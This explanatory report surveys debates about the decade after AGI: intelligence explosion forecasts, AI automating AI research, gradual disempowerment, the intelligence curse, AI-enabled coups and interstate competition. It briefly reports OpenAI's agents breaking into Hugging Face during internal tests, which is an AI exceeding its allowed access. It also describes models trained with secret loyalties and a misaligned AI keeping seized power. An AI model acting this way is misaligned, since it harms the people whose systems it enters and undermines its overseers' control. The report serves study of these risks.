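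The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion might keep progress going after AI reaches the hardware limits. But the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the AI software. Most inventions don't speed up research enough to sustain a similar loop. The first successful office photocopier, released in 1959, saved some library trips for researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI will meet the condition. Their conservative scenario doesn't include the loop at all, so someone could doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen and still expect a century's worth of progress in a decade.

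### Can thinking replace experiments?

The equation models research as thinking alone. A million AI chemists would still have to share the world's laboratories, and drug trials take years partly because doctors have to wait to see how patients respond.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace of progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Even if medicine stood still, rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might add up to a century's worth. If laboratory time were scarce, AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. To be cautious, they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold in the web edition, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

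They also expect robots to eventually relieve the shortage of physical labour. Robots could build factories that made more robots, so industry could expand without waiting for human workers. Today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Mass production tends to make machines much cheaper; the price of solar panels per watt, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

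This reply is only partly convincing. A footnote in the paper, crediting the economist Phil Trammell, describes a different model, in which AI researchers first do the work that can be shared among many of them. The remaining work must be done in sequence, so extra researchers help less and less. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is above the 15% or so needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, but the model ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear". In the paper's main equation, the same increase in effort would at first make progress more than 100,000 times faster. Bloom and colleagues' data cover only a 20-fold increase in researchers, so they can't show which model would be right for a ten-million-fold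 increase.

Progress could also be very uneven. A century's worth of technology might include a lot of new software but hardly any new medicines, because medicines need clinical trials and software doesn't. The software could still overwhelm governments if it included new hacking tools.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower change. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. They offer this as the median outcome and don't claim to be certain. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

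Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that a discovery has to go through several stages before it changes much: invention, products, adoption, and finally changes to organisations, laws and norms. Narayanan's slides give large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product built on them. Early adopters use such products to make simple apps. Later changes, such as extreme personalisation, take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation does not cover how long the later stages take.

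Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in *AGI is not a milestone*, in a newsletter named after the original essay. They expect AGI to differ from the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and which soon helped to end a war. In their view, no particular level of ability will mark AGI's arrival, and a company that announces AGI will not have changed how anyone else works.

People who expect a delay give several reasons. Firms must develop useful products, retrain their staff and reorganise their work, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Regulation also limits what AI can do. Society won't let AI run large medical experiments on people, so an AI couldn't fully replace a medical researcher however clever it was. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged below 3%, and the period was remarkable because that growth lasted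 for decades.

Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that a shortage of new findings holds science back. They expect the weakest sector to limit long-run growth, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the fastest fields to raise average technological progress. Both claims could be true, since long-run growth and average technological progress are different things. An abundance of excellent software would raise the average, but people would still need houses, and getting permission to build one can take years.

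Some evidence from the labour market fits the slow view. Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay, notes that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, who had seemed vulnerable to automation. He also quotes François Chollet, who could not name any job from 2022 that AI could do end to end. This counts against people who expected immediate mass replacement, but it is weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, because the acceleration they describe begins only when AI matches all human researchers.

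### Does slow adoption make the transition slow?

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the speed of discovery with the speed of adoption. AI might make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, but hospitals and schools might take another thirty to use them. Most people would then experience a gradual change.

Some dangerous technologies need very few users. A new biological weapon could kill millions even if only one group used it, and a government could use AI for surveillance long before most accountants had changed how they work. So slow adoption gives workers more time to adjust without necessarily giving security agencies more time to prepare.

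Falling costs might also speed up adoption. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford today's most expensive AI work, even if the best systems stopped improving. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization". Lower costs would remove one obstacle to adoption, but a hospital that can afford AI diagnoses still has to decide who is responsible when one is wrong.

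Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people can limit how much power they give to AI, and that businesses have strong incentives not to deploy it without oversight. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows a gap in this argument. The agents were running in internal tests, so the usual incentives to be careful when deploying to customers took effect too late to prevent it.

A more serious problem for the slow view is that AI research may need very little adoption. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that *Lab vs. Life* compares with the essay, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its own lab. The company is the first to use its own AI, and it can change how it works without waiting for the rest of the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI research is also limited by computing power and money, and that some abilities may require data from real-world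 use. They add that researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas and neglect those that could lead to breakthroughs.

They admit they could be wrong about this. If AI did improve itself without limit, they would expect some sudden effects even if most industries adopted it slowly. Narayanan made the same exception in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion, causes a break with the past. One section of the talk was titled "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement".

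Another critique, the 2026 LessWrong forum post *ai is not normal technology*, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be right.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues ask what could happen after AI reaches roughly the level of a median person. They would call a system superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of experts who had spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and did the work in perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe four routes to superintelligence, and development could follow all four at once.

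The most familiar route is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Even if no single system became cleverer than a person, a company might run millions of human-level systems at many times human speed. Their combined work could exceed anything people could do, if the supply of chips and electricity kept growing.

A second possible route is a new design, such as AI that learns from far less data or uses far less energy. Genewein and colleagues think such breakthroughs are nearly impossible to forecast, which is a reason to distrust any precise date for superintelligence.

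Large groups of AGIs could also become superintelligent together, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. An AGI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But human groups do well partly because their members have different skills, and nobody knows how much copies of the same model would gain by working together.

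The last route is recursive self-improvement, which has three forms in their account:

- AI can write better code and design better chips for the next generation.
- It can produce data that later systems learn from. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in this way, by playing against itself.
- Groups of AIs can divide their work and use the time they save to specialise further. The human comparison is Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

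In theory, AI self-improvement could be faster than exponential. Each doubling takes the same time in exponential growth, but in hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so the first doubling might take a year, the second six months and the third three months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into two years. That can't happen in reality, because shortages eventually slow the growth and the curve flattens into an S shape. Genewein and colleagues don't know how far AI could get before it flattens.

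They list seven possible bottlenecks, each with something that might overcome it:

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies run out of good new material for training | Simulations and data made by AI |
| Money, chips and energy | Demand grows faster than supply | Income from AI products and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks | The current approach can't reach AGI | New designs |
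| Harder research | Easy discoveries run out | AI that chooses better experiments |
| Human concepts | AI trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or larger groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score superhuman work | Help from AI, though the problem remains open |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to restrictions | Competition between companies and countries |

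Evaluation is especially important for self-improvement. Every chess game has a clear result, which showed whether a change to AlphaZero had helped. A new theory of how to train AI might take months of expensive experiments to check, and people may have trouble judging work they don't understand. Without a good measure of progress, an AI might make its successors worse without detecting it.

Genewein and colleagues don't say which bottlenecks will matter most. They estimate that effective computing power (hardware growth combined with efficiency gains) grows about 10-fold a year, compared with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 25-fold. Over ten years, that gap compounds to a difference of nearly 10,000-fold. Any forecast of the decade after AGI based on today's trends is similarly sensitive to the assumed growth rate, so evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research would be more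 useful than another extrapolation.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Weak versions of the feedback loop already exist. Researchers use AI to write code and plan experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI, and has improved the circuits of chips that went into production. Clark (2026) goes much further in *Import AI 458*, offering the opinion that people "might soon" be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he knows more about unreleased systems than most outsiders but also has a financial interest in their success.

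At the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026), the start-up Recursive reported that its automated research system had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, in a public contest where people had already set 83 records. On another small model, the system found a way to reach the same performance 1.3 times faster. The company's own figures suggest that AI can make real improvements even after many skilled people have searched for them, though the first gain is less than 3%. Both tasks can be scored quickly and clearly, so they avoid the evaluation problem that could hold back more ambitious research.

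Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It found no sustained twofold acceleration over the same work. Both results can be true. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project would then take 74% of its original time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast.

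This is a rough calculation. Claude may also speed up work it doesn't lead, which would make the true gain larger. But Claude's own work takes time and people have to supervise it, which would make the gain smaller. A given share of the work also may not take the same share of the time.

The index is good evidence that Claude's role at Anthropic grew quickly in half a year, but weaker evidence of the exact size of that role, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also covers only one company, so it doesn't show that AI is close to matching the world's researchers. The other finding rules out a lasting doubling of speed at Anthropic so far, but not a smaller acceleration, which could still matter if it compounded.

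Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also doubt that the loop can sustain itself yet, judging the feedback loops "not currently strong enough". This is evidence against the claim that an intelligence explosion has already begun. It is much weaker evidence about next year, because a judgement about current systems can go out of date quickly when AI's share of the work is changing this fast. Progress could also slow as AI takes over more of the work, if the tasks left to people are the hardest to automate, such as deciding which research questions to pursue.

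Kapoor and Narayanan want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement even though they doubt it will happen, and Genewein and colleagues also want people to track it. The share of work that AI leads would be a poor warning sign on its own, since it could reach 90% while researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments. A better sign would be how long a company takes to improve its models by a given amount, adjusted for the computing power it used. If that time kept shrinking while the supply of chips and human researchers stayed the same, recursive self-improvement would probably be under way. AI companies own most of the data needed to check this.

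## Why might aligned AI not be enough for a good outcome?

Solving alignment would not guarantee a good outcome, because an AI can do exactly what its user wants and still leave most people worse off. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, and perfectly aligned AI could have made it more effective at this. Harm can also come from choices that look sensible to everyone who makes them, such as replacing an expensive worker with a cheaper machine. Some risks in an aligned world therefore depend on bad intent, such as someone plotting a coup, but gradual disempowerment could result from ordinary competition alone.

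### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People have some deliberate control over these systems through votes, strikes and boycotts, but they also have influence because their work is needed. A government that needs engineers has a reason to build schools whether or not voters ask for them. Nobody knows how much of this good treatment depends on people being needed, since no society has ever managed without human labour.

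If AI can do the work and the thinking more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and strikes lose their force. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, even if no AI ever rebelled, losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state would compound until people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI can cut its prices, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Firms whose managers check every decision may also be too slow to compete. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, so employers find fewer skilled people and have another reason to buy AI.

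As wages fall, households have less to spend, and AI-run businesses produce less for them and more for each other. In the milder version, people live well on dividends or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, they have to bid against these businesses for land and energy, and some necessities might become unaffordable even while entertainment is almost free.

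Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs and customs as well as art. Customs have always needed people to carry them on, which limited how harmful they could become. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, struggles to last. But if AI systems write stories, recommend them and discuss them with one another, an idea can spread without doing people any good. An early and fairly harmless case is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

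Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has historically given rulers a reason to extend education and political rights. AI could do much of the policing and administration, and could also draft laws so complicated that citizens would need an AI to understand their own rights. One invented example of the effect on taxes is a country that taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and whose companies automate most of their work over twenty years.

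| Invented figures, in billions | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 570 |
| Total tax revenue | 260 | 615 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

The government now has more than twice as much money as it had before automation. Suppose it could spend 10 billion a year on schools that raise wages by 10%. Before automation, the schools would have brought in an extra 18 billion a year in wage tax. Now they would bring in only 4.5 billion, less than they cost. Spending the same 10 billion on data centres that raise profits by just 2% would bring in 11.4 billion. The government can easily afford the schools, but it no longer has a financial reason to build them.

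Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state cannot be relied on to fix the economy, or a healthy culture to restrain the state, because influence runs in both directions. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, then use the friendlier laws and attitudes to make more money. Fixing a problem in one area can also move it to another. If the country in the example pays every citizen an income from its tax on machines, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that hardly depends on them. If the government also regulates AI propaganda to protect voters, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

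The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people will no longer be served once they are no longer needed. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. This shows that a group can keep its political power after it stops working, but not that everyone can do so at once. Pensioners have allies whose labour is still needed, because working people expect to grow old and have parents they care about.

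### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that their feedback loops all make matters worse. He regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. People have often fought over new technology, and they can refuse to use an invention even after someone has built it.

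Expectations can also change events before the technology arrives. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks that fear of AI could similarly set off mass movements or political ruptures well before AI can replace most workers. He calls such a break a "social singularity". It might stop the slide towards disempowerment, but it might also be more disruptive than the AI itself.

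Jedlička is right that the main argument gives too little weight to resistance, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. They argue that companies and countries that refuse to automate will eventually lose to those that don't. Their argument is persuasive for a single firm, but less so when a law binds a whole industry or a treaty binds the main rivals.

The timing of job losses and wage changes may matter more. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by economic simulations, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is roughly right, workers will have little reason to protest while they have the most leverage, and by the time their pay collapses, a strike will have little effect. If job losses come early and are highly visible, Jedlička's prediction of serious conflict looks much more plausible.

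### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument about incentives. They think governments and large companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and weakens the second, because people without an income have trouble making demands.

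Drago and Laine compare this future with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or another resource. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, which economists call the resource curse. A ruler who can sell oil earns little by educating the population. Drago and Laine doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund schools, even if, as some people argue, parents will always want human teachers.

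Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse has taken hold if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022.

People in real oil states have fared very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, think autocrats build welfare states when they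 face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make such threats less credible.

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The strongest objection to the intelligence curse is that many rich countries will enter the transition with working courts and elections, so they may turn out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea.

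But Norway still gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs nurses, soldiers and civil servants. A democracy that needed almost none of its citizens' work would be in a more extreme position than any country in the oil studies.

The analogy fails in other ways too:

- Oil runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop the rest of the economy. Saudi Arabia, for example, is trying to diversify. AI won't run out, so that incentive would be weaker.
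- An oil state still needs people to run its bureaucracy and army. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace these people as well.
- Oil stays where it is, so a government can tax it heavily. An AI company may be able to move abroad. A country that taxed AI to support its citizens might fall behind one that didn't.
- Governments may see AI coming years in advance and can pass laws before most of the money arrives. Few countries prepare their institutions in case someone strikes oil.

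The first three differences make AI look worse than oil, and the last makes it look better. Drago and Laine also use the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example, but it is weak evidence because the country's $24 trillion in untapped minerals earns its rulers nothing, and because the country has suffered a long series of wars.

Drago and Laine think powerful actors will neglect ordinary people by default. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar future, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to take seriously. The oil evidence can't settle which view is right. It shows that an incentive to neglect people exists and that good institutions can overcome it when those institutions still need a lot of human work.

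### Seizing power with loyal machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a more abrupt loss of power. In *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought in 2025, they argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

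Coup plotters today, like dictators, need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order or leak the plan. AI systems that can do these people's jobs, and do them loyally, remove the need to persuade anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make this easier:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves personally. An AI officer built to obey the president would carry out an illegal order that a human officer might reject.
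- An AI could have a secret loyalty. An insider at an AI company might train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its customers. If the army then bought the model, he would have hidden influence over the army.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking. Courts, journalists and rival officials would have to respond without comparable help.

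The argument depends on AI being able to replace enough of the people who hold a state together. Some of their work is physical, such as controlling an angry crowd in the capital, so a plotter who could hack a ministry would probably still need military drones or robots, or enough human soldiers willing to go along. Opponents with equally good AI might also detect the plot. A coup therefore looks most plausible when AI progress accelerates rapidly and one group can get far ahead before outsiders understand what it has.

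Someone plotting a coup with AI must also trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that someone who gives an AI the power to overthrow a government can't easily use people to control it afterwards. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. That risk should discourage a sensible plotter, but solving alignment would remove it. The danger of a coup would then depend on whom the AI obeys and which orders it refuses.

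### Can goodness compete?

In a talk at the July 2025 workshop on life after AGI, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised the longer-term problem of whether good values can survive competition. He was sure that human labour can't, at least in the long run, but he distinguished labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard does none of the guarding, yet the guard's work serves the parent's concern for the children. Similarly, people could let AI do all the work and still decide what the work is for.

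Even perfectly aligned AI might not lead to a good outcome, because some values may be a disadvantage in themselves. In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Schaeffer (2025) recorded that Carlsmith distinguished the cost of aligning an AI from costs "imposed by values themselves". For example, a firm whose AI refuses to deceive customers loses some sales, even if building in that refusal cost nothing.

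Carlsmith also distinguished two kinds of harmful competition. In the first, such as an arms race, both countries pay for weapons that make neither safer, and both would prefer to have fewer. Because they want the same outcome, they can escape the race if they find a way to make promises that each can trust, though this is hard in practice.

The problem is harder when one side values the competition itself. Carlsmith starts from the strategy-stealing assumption, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with happy beings. Neither has an advantage, because both first need resources, and the second can gather them in the same way as the first and then use them differently.

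The assumption fails against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to expand as fast as possible. When locusts reach a galaxy, they might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to build something in the galaxy won't do that, so it falls behind. It also can't negotiate with the locusts, since they don't regard the burning as a waste.

Nobody knows whether such agents will exist, or whether using up resources would really make them faster. Someone already settled in a galaxy may also be able to defend it easily. One commenter on the talk put the chance of that at about 80%, in which case ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Good values can also be an advantage, since people prefer to trade with partners who keep their word.

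Carlsmith's worry seems stronger in a more ordinary form, in which leaders who stop to consider whether adopting a new technology is wise may lose to leaders who don't. He prefers to constrain some forms of competition, but anyone able to do that worldwide would have enormous power and could use it to lock in their own values.

### Does competition between states hurt their citizens?

At the same workshop, Morgan MacInnes of the University of Toronto applied a similar idea to states, in an argument he developed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. A state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other states. States with uncompetitive institutions tend to lose wars or influence, or to copy their rivals. So a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat their people badly.

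*The Intelligence Curse* describes a model from the 2024 paper *Anarchy as Architect*. Each possible society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and only sufficiently competitive societies survive. Suppose, with invented scores, that an industrial democracy has 10 for each. AI then makes two new societies possible: an automated democracy, with 15 for welfare and 14 for competitiveness, and an automated autocracy, with 4 and 20. If a state needs at least three-quarters of the strongest state's competitiveness to survive, the threshold rises to 15 and only the autocracy meets it. AI has then raised the best possible welfare from 10 to 15 but lowered actual welfare from 10 to 4.

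One historical example is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed rulers to arm a large part of the population. Power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. AI could reverse these effects if a small group with autonomous weapons could defeat a mass army.

Schaeffer couldn't tell whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. That is understandable, because both premises are almost truisms but the conclusion is alarming. The conclusion depends on how strong the competitive pressure is. Outright conquest has been rare since 1945, and many weak states survive even though their institutions would make them lose a major war. If the survival threshold in the example were half the strongest state's competitiveness instead of three-quarters,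 the automated democracy would survive comfortably.

Liam Patell of the research institute GovAI answered MacInnes in the next talk. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or die out among competing players, to argue that when there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare.

A standard repeated game, simpler than an evolutionary model, illustrates how this can happen. Each year, two rival governments choose whether to spare their citizens or squeeze them to pay for more weapons. The payoffs are invented. If both spare their citizens, each government gets 3 points. If only one squeezes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both squeeze, each gets 1.

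Suppose each government will squeeze forever once the other has done so. A government that breaks the peace gains 2 points this year and loses 2 points in every later year. It does better to keep sparing its citizens if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. With δ as the weight it puts on next year, the condition is:

2δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2

So competition doesn't have to destroy welfare, but the game also has a bad equilibrium, in which both governments squeeze their citizens and neither gains by stopping alone. The good equilibrium depends on retaliation. If a one-year lead in AI gave one government a decisive strategic advantage, its rival might never get the chance to punish it. A third state also makes the good equilibrium harder to sustain, because the first two can't punish it by squeezing their own citizens without also threatening each other.

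MacInnes and Patell can both be right, because MacInnes shows that competition can lower welfare and Patell shows that it need not do so between two states. The two-state case matters in practice because the United States and China lead the AI race, but a treaty between them wouldn't bind every other country or company. Which argument applies depends on how quickly one government could detect the other's move and whether it could still respond.

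Historical research supports part of MacInnes's argument. *Technological Change and the International System* found that, over two hundred years, states adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more of them. This suggests that competition will speed up governments' use of AI, but it doesn't show that citizens suffer as a result. It also suggests that a world with two dominant powers might put less pressure on governments than one with many.

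*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition between states makes them more centralised only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. It also questions whether outside threats make rulers extract more from their people, since leaders try to maximise their resources anyway. If so, a peace agreement between AI powers would protect citizens less than Patell's result might suggest.

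Drago and Laine doubt all three ways in which some people hope AI will end these pressures: by creating so much wealth that nobody needs to compete, by letting one actor win outright, or by helping rivals cooperate. They point out that geopolitical tension has risen during the richest period in history. A single winner might be corrupt, and nobody could then remove it. They are more hopeful about AI that helps people coordinate, but they expect AI to replace workers first.

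### Testing the arguments

There are almost no direct tests of this concern from 2025 and 2026, partly because no state yet relies on AI for its income. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that respond to visible crises and neglect slow ones, which erodes their ability to make decisions without AI. In the simulation, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. Standard safeguards, such as giving people a way to contest AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

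These figures follow from the equations and starting values that Sahoo chose, so they aren't a forecast of when any real government would reach that point. The simulation shows that his assumptions are enough to produce gradual disempowerment, but not whether they are true.

Research on culture has come closer to testing the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. At the July 2025 workshop, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on a feedback loop in which language models' output influences what people write, which in turn influences the models, until a belief or practice becomes fixed. This work bears on one part of the argument, but it doesn't show that the resulting beliefs harm people or that cultural changes spread to the economy and the state.

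Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of popular content that people create. Governments could collect some of these figures now. The most useful comparison for testing the intelligence curse would be between countries. If spending on schools and health fell fastest where revenue from wage taxes had shrunk most, that would be the first direct evidence for Drago and Laine's argument. If spending held up in democracies whose revenue came mostly from machines, the curse would seem much less likely to be the default outcome.

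## Why prepare now instead of leaving the problems to later AI?

A simple argument against preparing for anything except alignment is that the work will be wasted whether or not superintelligence is aligned. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and nobody's plans for taxes or treaties will matter. If it is aligned, it can work out the taxes and treaties itself, far better than anyone could today.

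In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the case for waiting. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today can only help in the few years before it does. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that changes what people want, because both will probably arrive late, when much better help is available. They would still like a few people to build expertise in these areas.

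Waiting makes sense in these cases because the problem will be much the same when the better AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this isn't true of several of the most serious problems.

### Problems that can't wait

Power grabs are the clearest case of a problem that can't be left to later AI. AI will probably pass through intermediate levels of ability before it becomes superintelligent, and a group could use an intermediate system to take control of a country or an AI company. Any later superintelligence would then work for that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive earlier than an AI takeover, because AIs could seize power more easily with help from people who already had some. Public debate could be damaged in a similar way if AI that mass-produces persuasive falsehoods arrives before AI that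 can help a society deal with them.

Sometimes the chance to act on a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. AI companies may also be setting precedents. James Tillman, whose work appears in Forethought's *Our research*, warns that today's choices about how AI should behave could govern far more capable systems, because training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations make those choices hard to change.

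Institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. Presidents and chief executives tend to serve for several years, so the people in charge when AI progress accelerates may still be in charge when the acceleration ends. Voters and company boards who want responsible leaders for that period have to choose them beforehand. AI researchers have influence now, but they would lose most of it once AI could do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines.

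The claim that aligned AI will solve the remaining problems also assumes that the right people will have access to it, consult it and listen to its advice. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. Politicians can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty instead. A superintelligent adviser might flatter them, or only a few company leaders might have access to it. Governments can start changing their procurement rules now, and saving even a few months could matter if decades of progress are about to happen within years.

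These replies justify preparing now only when an opportunity will disappear before AI can help people take it. Detailed rules for dividing up other star systems can probably wait, since nobody will settle one soon. But the first country to launch probes might claim those systems for good, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system. People could then use superintelligence to work out the rest later.

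### A deal between two powers

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rivals might each promise before a race to share the prize, but afterwards the winner has no selfish reason to share it.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a Forethought paper, gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Without a deal, the winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If they make a deal, each will get 5,000.

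In plain units there is almost nothing to choose between these options, because the gamble gives each side 5,000.5 units on average. But the example assumes that both governments have logarithmic utility, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them. Going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The values are then:

Gamble: ½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

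Equal split: log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 3.7

A guaranteed 100 units also has a value of 2, because log₁₀(100) = 2. Each government should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and the deal offers it 5,000. Together they need only 200 units to be as well off as without a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

The gain shrinks as the odds become less even:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
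|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

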